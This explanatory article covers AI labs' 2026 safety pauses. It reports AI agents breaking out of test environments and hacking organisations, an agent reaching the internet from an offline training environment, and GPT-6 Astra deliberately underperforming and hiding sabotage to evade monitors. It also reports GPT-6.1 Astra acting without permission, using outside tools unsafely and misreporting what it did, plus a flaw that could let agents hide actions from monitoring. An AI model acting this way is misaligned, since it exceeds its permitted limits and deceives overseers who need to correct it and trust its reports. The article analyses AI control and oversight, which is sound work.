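In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was not involved in the July incident, but OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached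 that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing. When Astra came out on 3 September, users could ask it for defensive work such as a security review of code, but not for working attacks. OpenAI planned to give trusted users more of these abilities later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI could therefore make the restricted abilities more widely available by vetting more users, without retraining the model.

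The safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that they might wrongly stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops. If false alarms occurred at random, on average once per 100 hours of work, a 1-hour task would have a 1% chance of being stopped unnecessarily, and a 50-hour task would have a 39% chance. Even a monitor that rarely makes mistakes could therefore make an agent much less useful for long, unattended tasks.

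On several of OpenAI's tests, Astra was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and easier to keep within limits. It refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, the models were given very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also claims a Pareto improvement, because Astra handled unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. If these results are right, a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to control in every respect.

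But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage.

This makes some of OpenAI's other results harder to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitors caught only half as many of its acts. OpenAI found the evasion largely in tests where it had asked Astra for it, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's results also contrast with simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out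 unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it gave up on tasks less often in OpenAI's tests. But it also carried on without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this could be unsafe, and was not always truthful with users about what it had done.

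*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Jain's difficulty was getting an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

Suppose an agent meets an obstacle on 30 of 100 tasks. On 20 of them it is allowed to work around the obstacle, and on the other 10 the obstacle is a limit set by the user. An agent that always gives up completes 70 tasks, while one that always works around obstacles completes all 100 but breaks 10 limits. A developer who can build only these two agents has to accept broken limits to get more tasks completed. An agent that can tell the two kinds of obstacle apart completes 90 tasks and asks for permission on the remaining 10. The tradeoff is therefore real for developers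 who can't yet train agents to make this distinction, but it would shrink if they could.

The dishonest reports are harder to explain as an unavoidable side effect of persistence, because an agent that admits what it did can finish just as many tasks as one that lies about it. They look more like a fault in the training.

OpenAI kept the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and hopes to train it further and build later GPT-6 models from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement until a replacement is released. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* notes that OpenAI gave no new release date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have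 been good for users. If he is right, OpenAI gave up less usable capability than the cancellation suggests, because few firms would trust an agent that misreports its own work.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

After the July incident, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. OpenAI also stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the runs one by one. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research".

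OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitored. With a fixed amount of computing, that leaves room for about 83% as much work. If the figure stayed at 20% for larger models, the computing needed for monitoring would grow only in proportion to the work, which would be evidence against the scaling claim. But the estimate does not measure how much the monitors catch, and Astra had become harder to monitor.

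The second pause began after 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause a run if they can't dismiss an alert about a suspected breach of a critical boundary within 30 minutes. If those rules applied here, the monitor worked but staff responded too slowly.

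OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added safeguards. It had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. Some services there still had outside connections for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

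During the pause, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", so it was not a finished test that the company had to pass before restarting. The guidelines also don't cover the use of models after training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

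Some of the restrictions outlasted the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the new requirements slow model releases and that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. A model trained this way might become worse at using the live web, and any such loss would be in addition to the 11 days.

### Anthropic's pauses

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

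Anthropic paused some work later in the year anyway. After the July incidents, it stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and halted its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), Anthropic added a control that uses a program to detect when a model tries to get unauthorised internet access, block the action, end the task and alert a person. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks had to wait for a manual review or an update to that program. Anthropic also assigned 150 product engineers mainly to security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

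The delay announced on 30 November was different because no security problem had caused it, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic had updated its leading models, Mythos and Fable, in the preceding months, so its customers already had recent improvements.

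Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. The delay matters more when new models arrive more often. Researchers at a company that trains one model a year would work with an outdated model about 4% of the time, compared with 23% if the company trained one every two months.

### How much outsiders could check

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to overstate both their safeguards and their sacrifices. Phrases such as "great cost" are also too vague for anyone to compare the losses with the companies' revenue.

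Outside checks have so far been partial. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

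In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

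### Inherent conflict or late assurance

One interpretation of these events is that OpenAI and Anthropic had, or could have had, good enough methods of control but applied them too late. OpenAI tested this for the July incident and concluded that the safeguards already on its public products, which the agents had been running without, would have prevented it. Many of the weaknesses its engineers later repaired were software flaws and badly configured services, which they could have looked for earlier. The work would still have cost money, but much of it could have happened alongside training instead of interrupting it.

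But late security work is only part of the explanation. Anthropic blamed its own incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on its models, which had rationalised their behaviour and been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Tighter security around a model does not remove those tendencies. OpenAI also had to pause a second time within weeks of strengthening its systems, so its first repairs were incomplete.

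The other interpretation is that control becomes harder as models become more capable. OpenAI's leaders have moved towards this view. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded human understanding. OpenAI also says it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises. But Altman and Brockman would allow the limits to change as confidence in safety methods grows, so their position is closer to this interpretation than to the claim that more capability necessarily means less control.

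The proposal could also help OpenAI commercially. The company says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Common limits would bind its competitors too. Restraint by one company can also make restraint easier for another. Mowshowitz suggested that the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic far enough ahead to hold back its own next models.

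Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for what it is trying to build. The events of 2026 can't settle that disagreement, because they involved systems that people could still stop.

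Later models could provide better evidence. If assurance was only late, the monitoring and secure systems the companies built in 2026 should carry over, and each new model should need less extra time. If control gets harder faster than capability grows, the delays should lengthen or the safeguards should fail more often. The two OpenAI pauses, of 14 and 11 days, are too few to show a trend, and they covered different work.
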